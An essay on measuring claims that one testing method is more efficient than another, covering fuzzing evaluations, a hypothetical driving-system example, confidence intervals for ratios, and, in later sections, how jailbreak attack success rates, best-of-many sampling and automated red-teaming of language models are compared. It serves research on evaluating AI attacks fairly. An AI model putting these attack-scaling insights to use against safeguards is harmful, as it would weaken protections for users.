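The method was ten times better than random testing after 500 samples when measured by number of samples, but it is never more than 1.7 times better when measured by total time. It is faster than random testing only if the developer wants between 50 and about 165 failures. With fewer, the time it saves is less than the time its set-up takes. Beyond about 165, the remaining failures are so hard for the method to find that each takes 400 minutes.

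If the developer had trained the method on 2,000 random tests of the current system instead, those tests would have found about 40 failures. A fair count would then include both the 2,000 tests and the failures they found.

Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers and found eight that divided computing resources unequally. Four of these gave the new fuzzer time for preprocessing, such as analysing the program's code, and then let it run for as long as its competitors. If the preprocessing takes six hours and the run takes 24, the new fuzzer has had 25% more time. Another paper gave its own fuzzer twice as many processor cores as the others. One of the eight cases was harmless, because the extra resources went to an existing method. The true number may be higher, since 23 other papers didn't describe their set-up well enough to tell.

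Leaving work out of the count can favour the competing method instead of the new one. *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (Weng, Capito and colleagues, 2021) tests a simulated robot that has to avoid colliding with another robot. Its method maps the positions and speeds from which the robot stays safe, and the share of situations outside the map gives a failure rate. This rate was 1.078% after an average of 5,250 simulation runs, while random testing gave 1.089% after 50,000. The paper also compares its method with importance sampling, but doesn't count the data collected beforehand to set up importance sampling. That omission favoured importance sampling, so it can't explain why most versions of the new method needed fewer runs.

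The tenfold saving over random testing is less certain, because it depends on when the random testing stopped. At a failure rate of 1.09%, an estimate from 50,000 random runs has a typical error of 4% of that rate. After 5,250 runs the typical error is 13%, which may be good enough for some purposes. The new method's estimate also differs from the random-testing estimate by less than the latter's typical error, so their agreement doesn't show that the new method is accurate to within 1%.

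### When each test takes longer

Even with no set-up time, a method can lose its advantage if each test takes too long. Böhme and Paul (2015) calculated this limit in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*. They imagine a program whose possible inputs fall into k groups. Within a group, either every input reveals the same error or none does, so one test is enough to check the whole group. An ideal systematic method tests each group once, in random order, and each test takes c units of time. Random testing takes one unit per test but may test the same group many times. The goal is to test groups that together contain a share x of all inputs.

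If the groups are all the same size, the break-even cost follows in three steps:

1. The systematic method has to test xk groups, which takes xkc units of time.
2. Each random test misses a given group with probability 1 − 1/k. After n tests, random testing has covered a share of 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−n/k). It therefore reaches x after about −k × ln(1 − x) units.
3. The two times are equal when c = −ln(1 − x)/x.

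By this calculation, the two methods take equally long to cover 80% of inputs when each systematic test takes 2.0 times as long as a test from the other method. The break-even ratio is 2.6 for 90% coverage and 4.7 for 99%. A systematic method that takes three times as long per test will therefore reach 90% coverage later than the other method but 99% coverage sooner.

Random testing covers more at first, when nearly every test lands in a new group, but falls behind as more of its tests land in groups it has already covered. With 100 groups and c = 2, random testing has covered 55% of inputs after 80 units of time, and the systematic method has covered 40%. Both reach 80% after 160 units. The pattern is the same for errors. If 15 of 1,000 groups reveal an error, random testing has found about eight after 800 units and the systematic method has found six. Both have found 12 after 1,600 units.

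For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper limit on c of 1/(ex − ex²), where e is about 2.718. At 90% the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic method that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will on average reach 90% later than random testing. The true break-even value of c can be much lower than the limit. At 99% the limit is 37, but in simulations with four different distributions of group sizes, the break-even value was never above 7. Real methods should have to be faster still, because they can't identify the groups perfectly and will test some groups twice and miss others.

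As in the dispute over adaptive random testing, slow tests allow more time for analysis, because c includes the time needed to run the test. But Böhme and Paul point out in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, an earlier version of the work, that analysis is likely to take longer for larger programs. If it does, random testing is generally more efficient for programs above a certain size.

Whether random or systematic testing is more efficient depends on what the tester wants to find. Random testing has the advantage when the goal is to cover a given share of inputs, because it tends to hit the largest groups of inputs first. In one simulation, most groups each contained less than a millionth of the inputs, and most of the 20 errors were in small groups. Random testing found fewer than three of the errors in 10,000 tests. A systematic method could have taken up to 100 times as long per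 test and still found as many errors in the same total time.

Böhme and Paul propose that a tester who starts with random testing switch methods once the expected wait for a new group exceeds c. If c is 2 and the groups are equal in size, the tester switches after random testing has reached half of them. In their simulations, this combination usually did better than either method alone, and otherwise did about as well as the better one.

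### Spreading the set-up over later tests

A good argument for leaving set-up out of a comparison is that a tester may do it once and use the result many times. Suppose the driving developer tests ten versions of the system with the same trained method and wants 100 failures from each. Random testing would take 50,000 minutes, and the guided method would take 12,000, including 2,000 for set-up. The ratio of random to guided time therefore rises from 1.7 for one version to 4.2 for ten. With more versions it approaches 5 rather than 10, because each guided sample takes twice as long as a random one.

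The gain for Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agents fell from 3,100-fold to 61-fold when measured in time. Spreading the training over many searches would raise it again, but only to about 770-fold.

The argument holds only if the method keeps working as the system changes. Developers repair the failures that a method finds, so a predictor trained on last month's failures may point to cases that no longer fail. If the driving developer has to retrain for every version, the ratio stays at 1.7. A study that relies on later use should test the method on a later version of the system, without retraining, and report how many uses it takes to break even. In the example, a developer who needs 100 failures breaks even in the first test, while one who needs a single failure from each version breaks even after 50 versions.

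### Weak, outdated and missing competitors

How useful an efficiency ratio is depends on its baseline. Heavy rain causes 120 of the 200 failures in the driving pool. If 1,200 of the scenarios have heavy rain, a tester who draws at random from those will have a yield of at least 10%. The guided method's yield of 20% is ten times that of random testing on the whole pool, but at most twice that of random testing on the heavy-rain scenarios. If the developers already suspected that rain was a problem, only the second ratio shows what the method adds.

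In fuzzing, where many earlier tools are available, Schloegel and colleagues judged that 30 of the 150 papers (20%) left out at least one relevant competitor. Another four (3%) didn't compare the new fuzzer with the tool it was built from, so readers can't tell whether the changes improved it. Leaving out a competitor can be reasonable if its code hasn't been released, because unreleased tools are hard to run. Of the 289 papers from which Schloegel and colleagues drew their sample, 23% had no shared code.

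A comparison can also be unequal because it uses an old version of the competitor. FuzzJIT, a fuzzer for the part of a browser that compiles JavaScript while it runs, reportedly covered 33% more of one browser engine's code than Fuzzilli did, and 21% and 16% more of two others. When Schloegel and colleagues repeated the comparison, FuzzJIT covered 2%, 3% and 12% less. They suspect that the original comparison used an old version of Fuzzilli, while FuzzJIT was built on a newer one, but they couldn't confirm this because FuzzJIT's developers didn't reply. Two of Schloegel's co-authors, Bernhard and Holz, also co-wrote the paper on Fuzzilli. That doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it would be worth having someone else repeat them.

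Finding out why a method beats the right competitors takes a separate test. DARWIN is a fuzzer that learns, as it runs, which kinds of changes to make to its inputs. To test whether the learning helps, Schloegel and colleagues built a copy of DARWIN that changes its preferences at random instead. They found no significant difference between the two. DARWIN ranked above AFL, the fuzzer it extends, but apparently for a reason other than its learning. A guided search for driving failures needs the same kind of check. If it uses a predictor to choose scenarios, the developer can replace the predictor's scores with random numbers and keep everything else the same.

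Many fuzzers start with a set of example files, called seeds, and modify them, so a comparison also depends on which seeds each fuzzer gets. In PolyFuzz's published code, PolyFuzz had 58 seeds for one program and its competitor Atheris had 39. PolyFuzz's seeds reached 814 parts of the program before any fuzzing, and Atheris's reached 218. PolyFuzz's developers said they had given all the fuzzers the same seeds in the published evaluation, but they hadn't kept the files. Across the review, eight papers used different seeds for different fuzzers. Three had a technical reason, such as a competitor that couldn't read a certain type of input.

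Differences in tuning are the hardest inequality to detect, because papers seldom report how much work went into each method. Developers know their own method well and may spend weeks adjusting it, then run a competitor with its default settings. Schloegel and colleagues repeat a safeguard from earlier guidelines, which is to tune on one set of programs and compare on another. This prevents developers from fitting a method to the test programs, but it doesn't ensure that they tuned the competitors as carefully as their own method.

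One advantage of plain random testing as a baseline is that there is little to tune and no old version to use by mistake. Its expected results also follow from the failure rate, so a reader can check them. A good comparison includes random testing as a fixed reference point, but mainly judges a method against the strongest available competitor.

(The case studies in this review don't show how common such problems are. Schloegel and colleagues chose eight papers to reproduce because something in each had caught their attention.)

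### Counting crashes instead of bugs

Two methods with equal resources can still be compared unfairly if the way of counting failures favors one of them. MemLock is a fuzzer that looks for inputs that make a program run out of memory. Its evaluation counted "unique" crashes, as reported by the fuzzer AFL. AFL treats a crash as unique if the program reached it by a new route, so a single bug can produce many unique crashes. MemLock also tracks how deeply the program's functions call one another, and Schloegel and colleagues note that this may inflate the number further.

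Tracing the crashes in three programs back to their causes showed that MemLock had found three bugs and AFL four, although MemLock had found significantly more unique crashes. MemLock's large lead in unique crashes therefore didn't correspond to a lead in bugs, though a difference of one bug is too small to show that AFL is better.

On another program, flex, MemLock found the claimed crashes only when the testers lowered the limit on a type of memory called the stack. The original evaluation also used a lowered limit, which the paper did not mention. Lowering the limit makes it easier for a program to run out of stack memory, the kind of failure MemLock is designed to find.

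The fuzzer counts unique crashes automatically, whereas tracing a crash to its cause can take an engineer hours. A reasonable compromise is to trace a random sample of each method's crashes, or to test both methods on programs with known bugs.

The measuring tool can favour one method. In the evaluation of FishFuzz, the testers used a copy of each program prepared for FishFuzz to measure how much code every fuzzer had reached. This copy contained extra checking code, which was counted as part of the program. Only FishFuzz had kept the inputs that reached the extra code, since the other fuzzers couldn't detect it and had discarded those inputs. On one program, FishFuzz appeared to reach 8.4% more code than its competitor, but the lead was 1.7% when measured with a neutral copy.

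### Comparing attack success rates

Tests of language models often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two such rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and if the requests and the judge measure those quantities accurately.

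Their main example of the first condition is a comparison that Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published in 2023. The new attack had a success rate of 89% on one model, against 31% for an established attack. But the new attack was judged on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the established attack was judged on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. If each response to a request has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be, so the same attack can have a success rate of 1% on one measure and 98% on the other.

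Success rates based on different numbers of responses per request can't be converted into each other without knowing how the chance of compliance varies between requests. Suppose a model always complies with 20% of requests and never with the rest. The success rate is 20% whether the tester collects one response per request or 49. If the model complies with every request 20% of the time, the rate is 20% with one response and practically 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a real model. Across most of the settings they tried, the single-response rate stayed near 20%, while the rate for the best of 49 varied widely.

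Repetition alone can look like a powerful attack. In one study, a small open model received 160 unaltered requests 50 times each and complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which also allowed about 50 attempts, the best of 17 published attacks succeeded 88% of the time on the same model, and most succeeded less than 60% of the time. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, an attack measured by its best of 50 attempts should be called effective only if it beats 50 plain repetitions.

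Counting the best of many attempts is reasonable if real attackers can try many times, but the other method then needs the same number of attempts. The established attack in the 2023 comparison also went through 500 rounds of optimisation for each request, so it may have used at least as much computation as the other attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest judging it on 392 of the 500 versions it produced along the way, so that both attacks are measured in the same way.

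The requests have to be harmful. Some of the 160 were for things like tips on using adult dating apps, which the developers' policies don't forbid on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two clearly wouldn't. A model that answers requests that aren't harmful gets a high attack success rate without doing anything wrong.

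### When the judge is wrong

The second condition also requires a reliable judge, which is often another language model. A judge can miss real failures or report failures that didn't happen. If the true failure rate is α, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of passes that it reports as failures.

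Applying the same judge to every system doesn't make the comparison fair. In one example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. Yet it reports failure rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. This happens if it flags 90% of the first system's failures and 30% of its passes, but 76% of the second system's failures and 16% of its passes.

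The same formula shows what a judge does to an efficiency ratio. Suppose random testing has a true yield of 2% on the driving system and a guided method has a true yield of 20%:

| Judge's errors | Random testing | Guided method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 20.0% | 10 |
| Misses half of all failures | 1.0% | 10.0% | 10 |
| Flags 1% of passes | 3.0% | 20.8% | 7.0 |
| Flags 5% of passes | 6.9% | 24.0% | 3.5 |
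| Flags 0.5% of random testing's passes and 25% of the guided method's | 2.5% | 40.0% | 16 |

Missed failures don't affect the ratio of guided to random yield as long as the judge misses the same share for both methods. False positives shrink the ratio even when their rate is the same for both, because they raise the random yield by a far larger proportion. The effect is much greater when failures are rare. For example, if the true yield is 1 in 100,000 for random testing and 1% for guided testing, the ratio should be 1,000. A judge that wrongly flags one pass in 1,000 reduces it to 11, and 99% of the failures it reports for random testing are false.

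The last row of the table shows how false positives can inflate a ratio. The judge might report a collision whenever two vehicles pass very close together. A guided method that looks for near misses will produce many such cases, while random testing will produce very few. With these error rates, even a guided method that found no more real collisions than random testing would appear more than ten times as good. The risk is greatest when the search uses the judge's verdicts to decide what to try next, because it will move toward whatever the judge flags.

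Judges' errors do differ between systems in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that used two judges, one based on fixed rules and the other on ChatGPT. Both often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. The rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

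A tester can correct the measured rates by rearranging the formula to get true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the judge that flags 5% of passes, this turns 6.9% and 24% back into 2% and 20%. The correction requires good estimates of both error rates for each method and each system, so people must check a sample of the judge's verdicts in each case. If only false positives are a concern, checking the reported failures is enough. In the near-miss example, 500 samples from each method would produce about 200 reported collisions for the guided method and 12 for random testing. A person who reviewed all 212 would find that about 100 of the guided method's collisions and 10 of random testing's were real.

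## What a claim of "k times more efficient" must show

The driving developer could truthfully say that the guided method is ten times as efficient as random testing, or four times, or 1.7 times, depending on the budget and on whether training time counts. A reader needs seven pieces of information to know what such a claim means:

| The claim must state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The measure, including what counts as a failure | Readers may mistake one kind of gain for another. Uesato and colleagues' predictor found a humanoid's first failure 3,100 times sooner, but estimated its failure rate only 34 times more efficiently. |
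| The budget or target | The tester can pick the point where the ratio is highest. In the driving pool it falls from 10 at 500 samples to 1 at 10,000. |
| The baseline | A weak baseline makes any method look good. The guided method's tenfold gain is at most twofold against random testing in heavy rain. |
| The costs included | Training and selection time drop out of the comparison. Counting them cuts the gain at 500 samples from 10 to 1.7. |
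| The number of independent runs | Luck can pass for a gain. With five runs each, two identical methods can easily differ threefold in their average wait for a first failure. |
| An interval for the ratio | "Four times" could mean almost no gain or a fourteenfold one. |
| The systems covered | Readers may expect the same gain on a system where the method does worse than random testing. |

### The uncertainty in a ratio

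Suppose a guided method finds 12 failures in 400 independent samples and random testing finds 3 in 400. The ratio is 4. But random testing could easily have found one failure or six instead of three, which would have made the ratio 12 or 2. Errors in a ratio multiply or divide it, so the usual approach is to calculate the interval for its logarithm and then convert back. Paciorek, Stone and Wehner (2017), in *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather*, recommend the logarithmic scale because the ratio itself has a lopsided distribution. The calculation has four steps:

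1. If a method finds a failures in n samples, the typical relative error of its yield is √(1/a − 1/n).
2. A small relative change in a number is almost the same as the change in its natural logarithm, so this is also the standard deviation of the yield's logarithm.
3. The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, and the variances of independent results add up. If the baseline finds b failures in m samples, the standard deviation is s = √(1/a − 1/n + 1/b − 1/m).
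4. The 95% interval runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96s) to the ratio multiplied by e^(1.96s).

Here s is 0.64 and e^(1.96s) is 3.5, so the interval runs from 1.1 to 14. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from random testing's three failures. Even if the developer knew the guided method's yield exactly, the interval would still run from 1.3 to 12.

Adding samples to the baseline usually makes the estimated ratio more precise than adding them to the guided method. For example, if the guided method's true yield is 20%, random testing's is 2%, and both use the same number of samples, random testing contributes 92% of the variance. For a fixed total number of samples in this example, drawing two guided samples for every seven random ones gives the most precise ratio.

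The formula is an approximation, but it works reasonably well even with small counts. Paciorek and colleagues compare an event that occurred in 129 of 400 simulations with one that occurred in 3 of 400. Their more elaborate method gives a 90% interval of 17 to 108 for the ratio, and the formula gives 17 to 112. *Comparison of the likelihood ratios of two diagnostic tests* (2024) tried several intervals on simulated medical data. For comparing how informative two tests' positive results are, it recommends the logarithmic interval at any sample size, but it recommends a different one for negative results.

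### When the baseline finds few failures, or none

A small baseline count also makes the ratio too high on average, because an unlucky baseline run raises it more than a lucky one lowers it. If random testing finds one failure instead of the expected three, the ratio rises from 4 to 12, but if it finds five, the ratio drops only to 2.4.

The next table shows both problems for a true tenfold gain, again with yields of 20% and 2%. The last column leaves out comparisons in which random testing finds nothing, because their ratio is undefined.

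| Samples per method | Failures expected from random testing | Typical 95% interval | Average overstatement of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 3.1 to 32 | 30% |
| 500 | 10 | 5.3 to 19 | 13% |
| 1,500 | 30 | 6.9 to 14 | 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 8.2 to 12 | 1% |

As a rule of thumb, the overstatement is about 1/b, where b is the number of failures the baseline is expected to find. Adding one to the baseline's count before dividing removes most of this overstatement. In the example with 12 failures against 3, that gives a ratio of 3 instead of 4.

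If the baseline finds nothing, the ratio is infinite, but the data can still support a lower bound. Paciorek and colleagues studied how much human emissions had raised the chance of a summer like the one Texas had in 2011. March to August was more than 2°C warmer than normal in 43 of 400 simulations with emissions and in none of the 400 without. One standard method gives a lower bound of 16 on the ratio with 95% confidence, and another gives 31. In the team's trials, the second method's bound was too high more often than it should be, so 16 is the safer figure.

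A tester can calculate a rough lower bound on k without software. If both methods used the same number of samples and one found no failures, the 3/n rule gives a bound of about a third of the number of failures the other found. For 43 failures, the bound is about 14.

With only a few failures, even this bound is not very informative. The actual 2011 heat was so extreme that only two simulations with emissions matched it, and none without emissions did. The two ways of calculating the lower bound give 0.74 and 1.04. The bound of 1.04 looks too optimistic, because if two identical test methods find two rare failures between them, there is a one in four chance that the first method found both.

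Some testers add half a failure to each count so that the formula works even when a count is zero, as in one interval described in *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022). For 43 failures against none, this gives a ratio of 87 and an interval from about 5 to 1,400. The 87 depends entirely on an unobserved half failure, so it shouldn't be the headline result.

More informative samples can help. Paciorek and colleagues also fitted a curve to the hottest simulated seasons, which raised the lower bound for the actual 2011 heat from about 1 to 12.8. A driving tester could similarly fit a curve to the smallest distances between vehicles. The bound then depends on the assumption that the curve still holds beyond the observed cases.

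### Resampling whole runs

The logarithmic interval requires independent samples, which a method that learns as it goes doesn't provide. For such methods, the tester can use the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the results already collected. It has to draw whole runs:

1. Do several independent runs of each method with the same budget, and record how many failures each run finds.
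2. From the list of guided runs, draw as many runs as the list contains, returning each one before the next draw. Some runs will come up twice and others not at all. Do the same for the baseline.
3. Divide the total failures in the drawn guided runs by the total in the drawn baseline runs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, sort the ratios, and discard the lowest 250 and the highest 250. The remaining ratios span the 95% interval.

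The method described earlier, which settles on one region of the driving pool, finds either about 100 failures in 400 samples or none. If five of its ten runs succeed and random testing averages eight failures per run, the ratio of total failures is 500/80, or 6.25. Treating all 4,000 samples per method as independent gives an interval of 5.0 to 7.9. Resampling whole runs gives roughly 2.4 to 11, because ten runs could easily have included two successes or eight.

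If the method involves random training, each run must include the training. Otherwise the interval describes only the one predictor the developer happened to train. If the runs come in pairs, for example because both methods started from the same scenarios, the tester should draw whole pairs.

The bootstrap tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few runs. If results roughly follow a bell curve, a correct interval for their average is about 20% wider than the bootstrap's with ten runs, and nearly 60% wider with five. If all the runs give the same result, the bootstrap interval has zero width.

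The bootstrap also fails when the baseline finds very few failures. If a tester resamples 400 individual results that include three failures, about 5% of the resampled sets will contain no failures. The ratio is infinite for those sets, so the 95% interval has no upper limit. Paciorek and colleagues warn against simply discarding such sets. Every version of the bootstrap they tried performed poorly in their trials with rare events.

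### Forty-seven vulnerabilities against twelve

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an automated system for red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The system found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while three human experts with the same number of queries found 12. The paper describes this as a discovery rate 3.9 times higher.

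It also gives counts for three other baselines, so readers can calculate the ratio for each. The intervals below assume that the counts vary like counts of independent rare events, but the results of an adaptive search may vary more.

| Baseline | Vulnerabilities found | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 | 9.4 | 3.7 to 24 |
| Human experts | 12 | 3.9 | 2.1 to 7.4 |
| Prompt templates | 18 | 2.6 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
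| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated system | 23 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |

The same experiment could support a claim of anywhere from two to nine times greater efficiency. The comparison with human experts matters to a company deciding whether to automate its testing. For someone choosing between automated systems, the relevant result is the twofold gain over AdvPrompter, which could plausibly be as small as 1.2-fold.

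In an appendix, Wei and colleagues report that their system beat every baseline on all six measures, with p-values below 0.001 from a rank-sum (Mann-Whitney) test. They mention repeated runs but don't say how many. With equal numbers of runs, a p-value that low requires at least seven per method, and with exactly seven, every run of the new system must have beaten every run of the baseline. If the experts did only three runs, the system would have needed at least 21.

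If the runs were independent, these p-values make luck an unlikely explanation for the system's lead on this model, but they don't show whether the lead is twofold or fourfold. Coverage is the share of six categories in which a method found a vulnerability. The significant difference in coverage is puzzling because AdvPrompter and the templates found vulnerabilities in all six categories in the published counts, and no system can do better than that. The difference could be significant only if these baselines missed categories in other runs.

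The paper also leaves unclear whether the 3.9-fold gain is per unit of time or per query. It defines discovery rate as vulnerabilities per unit of time, but 3.9 is 47 divided by 12, the ratio of the counts at an equal number of queries. Human experts presumably take much longer per query, so the gain per hour could be far larger.

A larger budget might shrink the ratio, because the new system gained little from extra prompts. It found 47 vulnerabilities with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit, when it used about 4,700 prompts according to its reported efficiency. A baseline that was still making progress after 1,000 prompts would therefore narrow the gap. The paper reports that the baselines stop making progress earlier than the new system, but it bases this on a 20-hour run plotted against time rather than prompts.

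Finally, the main results cover a single model. Wei and colleagues tried two others and used them only to check the general trend.

### Gains across several systems

A method tested on several systems has a gain for each one, and there are many ways to summarise them. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, developed a way to collect a small but varied set of a model's responses to a harmful request. They tested it on four open models and four sets of 100 requests, for 16 combinations. A request counted as a success if at least one of the responses was unsafe.

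With 64 responses per request, the new method succeeded on 96% of requests on average, compared with 70% for ordinary sampling. Both methods had the same number of final responses, which avoids the unequal comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise. Dividing the success rates for each of the 16 combinations gives the following:

| Summary of the 16 gains | Value |
|---|---|
| Range | 1.05 to 4.5 |
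| Median | 1.3 |
| Geometric mean | 1.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.6 |

The largest gain, a factor of 4.5, comes from one combination where ordinary sampling succeeded on only 18% of requests. Where ordinary sampling already succeeded on 95%, no method could have improved on it by more than about 5%. The extreme result raises the geometric mean somewhat but hardly changes the median. A reader deciding whether to use the method on a new model also needs to know the range of gains.

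The 16 gains come from only four models, so they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence about new models. The geometric mean gain was 2.3 for Llama 2 7B and between 1.1 and 1.3 for each of the other three. To estimate the average gain on models of this kind, a tester can take the logarithms of those four means, calculate an ordinary confidence interval for their average, and convert it back, which gives 0.9 to 2.4. The method did better in all 16 combinations, so it very probably helps on models like these, but four models are too few to tell by how much.

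The paper's best-known claim, by Hajra and colleagues, is that their method matches the success rate of 1,024 ordinary responses with 8% to 29% of the computation. The success rates support the first part of this claim, since with 64 final responses the method reached at least 97% of the baseline's success rate in every combination.

The saving is in sampling time, which was measured on two of the four models with responses of different lengths. On Qwen3-14B, the method took 29% of the baseline's time for responses of 512 tokens (word fragments) and 8% for responses of 4,096 tokens. On Llama 2 13B, it took 10% to 17%. But the success rates all come from 512-token responses, so the tests on Qwen3-14B show that the method achieves similar success about 3.4 times faster. A claim of 12 times faster would combine the success rate for 512-token responses with the time saved on 4,096-token responses.

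The baseline may also be larger than necessary. In several combinations, ordinary sampling succeeded on every request with 1,024 responses, but it might have done so with 300. A fair comparison would use the smallest number of ordinary responses that reaches the same success rate. If that number is below 1,024, the saving would be smaller.

Two other figures in the paper's summary are easy to misread. The summary reports that the method beats its competitors "by 26% - 40%", but these are percentage points. Going from 45% to 83%, for example, is a gain of 38 points, or a ratio of 1.8. The summary also reports "33% and 41% greater reductions" in unsafe behaviour after retraining a model on the failures found. Retraining on the new method's failures lowered the success rate of later attacks from 75% to 24%, while retraining on those of two competitors lowered it to 36% and 41%. The new method's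 remaining rate is therefore 33% and 41% lower than the competitors' rates, but its reduction is 31% and 50% greater than theirs.

The claim of comparable success holds for the four models in the main tests but not for a fifth, larger model, Qwen3-32B, which Hajra and colleagues also report. On that model, the method succeeded on 43% of requests, while 1,024 ordinary responses succeeded on 56%. It still did much better than 64 ordinary responses, which succeeded on 15%.

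### Tuning and testing on the same systems

Testers often try many versions of a method and report the best one. If they measure its gain on the same systems they used to choose it, they will overestimate the gain, partly because of luck and partly because the version suits those systems in particular.

The results in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) show how large this effect can be. The study repeated earlier research on choosing test cases, this time with language models that classify program code. The models' tasks were to detect clones (pieces of code that do the same thing), security vulnerabilities, and technical debt (code that its developers have marked as needing improvement). The study covers 17 trained models and 84 guided methods, each combining one of 12 selection strategies with one of seven scores for how risky a case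 looks. It ran each method 30 times per model, and the detailed results are for 200 samples.

The best method for each task found 2.4 times as many failures as random testing for clones, 1.6 times for technical debt and 1.2 times for vulnerabilities. These are three different methods, however. A tester facing a new task has to pick one without knowing the results:

| Method | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities | Geometric mean |
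|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each task, chosen afterwards | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Best for clones | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Best for technical debt | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Best for vulnerabilities | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

A stricter check is to choose the method with the best results on two tasks and measure its gain on the third. Doing this for each task in turn gives gains of 1.5 for clones, 1.05 for technical debt and 0.9 for vulnerabilities. Their geometric mean is 1.1, compared with 1.7 when the choice and the measurement use the same tasks, so most of the apparent gain came from choosing the method after seeing its results on those tasks.

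This is a harsh test, because the three tasks differ a lot and a tester could use other knowledge to choose. For example, the paper recommends using scores based on the model's uncertainty to find failures, and most of the combinations that do consistently well use them. One of these combinations gained 2.3, 1.3 and 1.2 on the three tasks, though it too is easier to identify after seeing the results.

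Thirty runs make the averages precise. For clones, random testing found an average of 40.6 failures per run, with a typical error of about 0.6. But the clone results come from only three models, with accuracies from 66% to 99%, and more runs on those models can't show how the methods would do on others.

The published table seems to contain averages and standard deviations, although the paper describes them as medians and interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the results). Based on the accuracies of the nine technical-debt models, random testing should find 79 failures per run on average, with a median of about 65. The published "median" is 79.8. The published spread is 25.5, which matches the standard deviation between the models (25.6) and not their interquartile range (44). The figures for the other two tasks fit the same pattern. Because the spread mostly reflects differences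 between models, a reader can't use it to calculate an interval for the gains, and the paper doesn't give one.

The study is clearer than most about what its methods save. They save human checking, because an expert has to judge each selected case, but not computation, because they run the model on the whole pool before selecting any cases. For clones, this takes about 19 seconds per 1,000 cases, or a little over two hours for the full pool of 415,416. That computation is worthwhile if an expert needs several minutes per case, but not if a program can check the answers automatically.

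### "10 times more efficient", rewritten

Suppose the driving developer wants to publish the guided method's tenfold gain. The developer does 20 runs of each method, retraining the guided one every time. The developer also adds a stronger baseline, counts the different faults, and tries the method on the next version of the driving system. With invented results for these extra tests, "10 times more efficient" becomes:

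> In 500 scenarios from a pool of 10,000, the guided method finds 100 collisions on average and random testing finds 10. The ratio is 10, with a 95% interval of 8.6 to 11.6 from resampling 20 whole runs of each method. Individual guided runs found between 72 and 127 collisions, and a person confirmed each collision. Random testing limited to heavy rain finds 50 collisions, which reduces the ratio to 2.0 (1.8 to 2.2). The guided method finds fewer different faults than random testing on the whole pool, 3.0 compared with 3.4. It takes 3,000 minutes to find 100 collisions, including 2,000 minutes of training, while random testing takes 5,000. Random testing is faster for finding fewer than 50 collisions. On the next version of the driving system, without retraining, the ratio was 6 (5.1 to 7.0). Nobody has tested the method on another developer's system.
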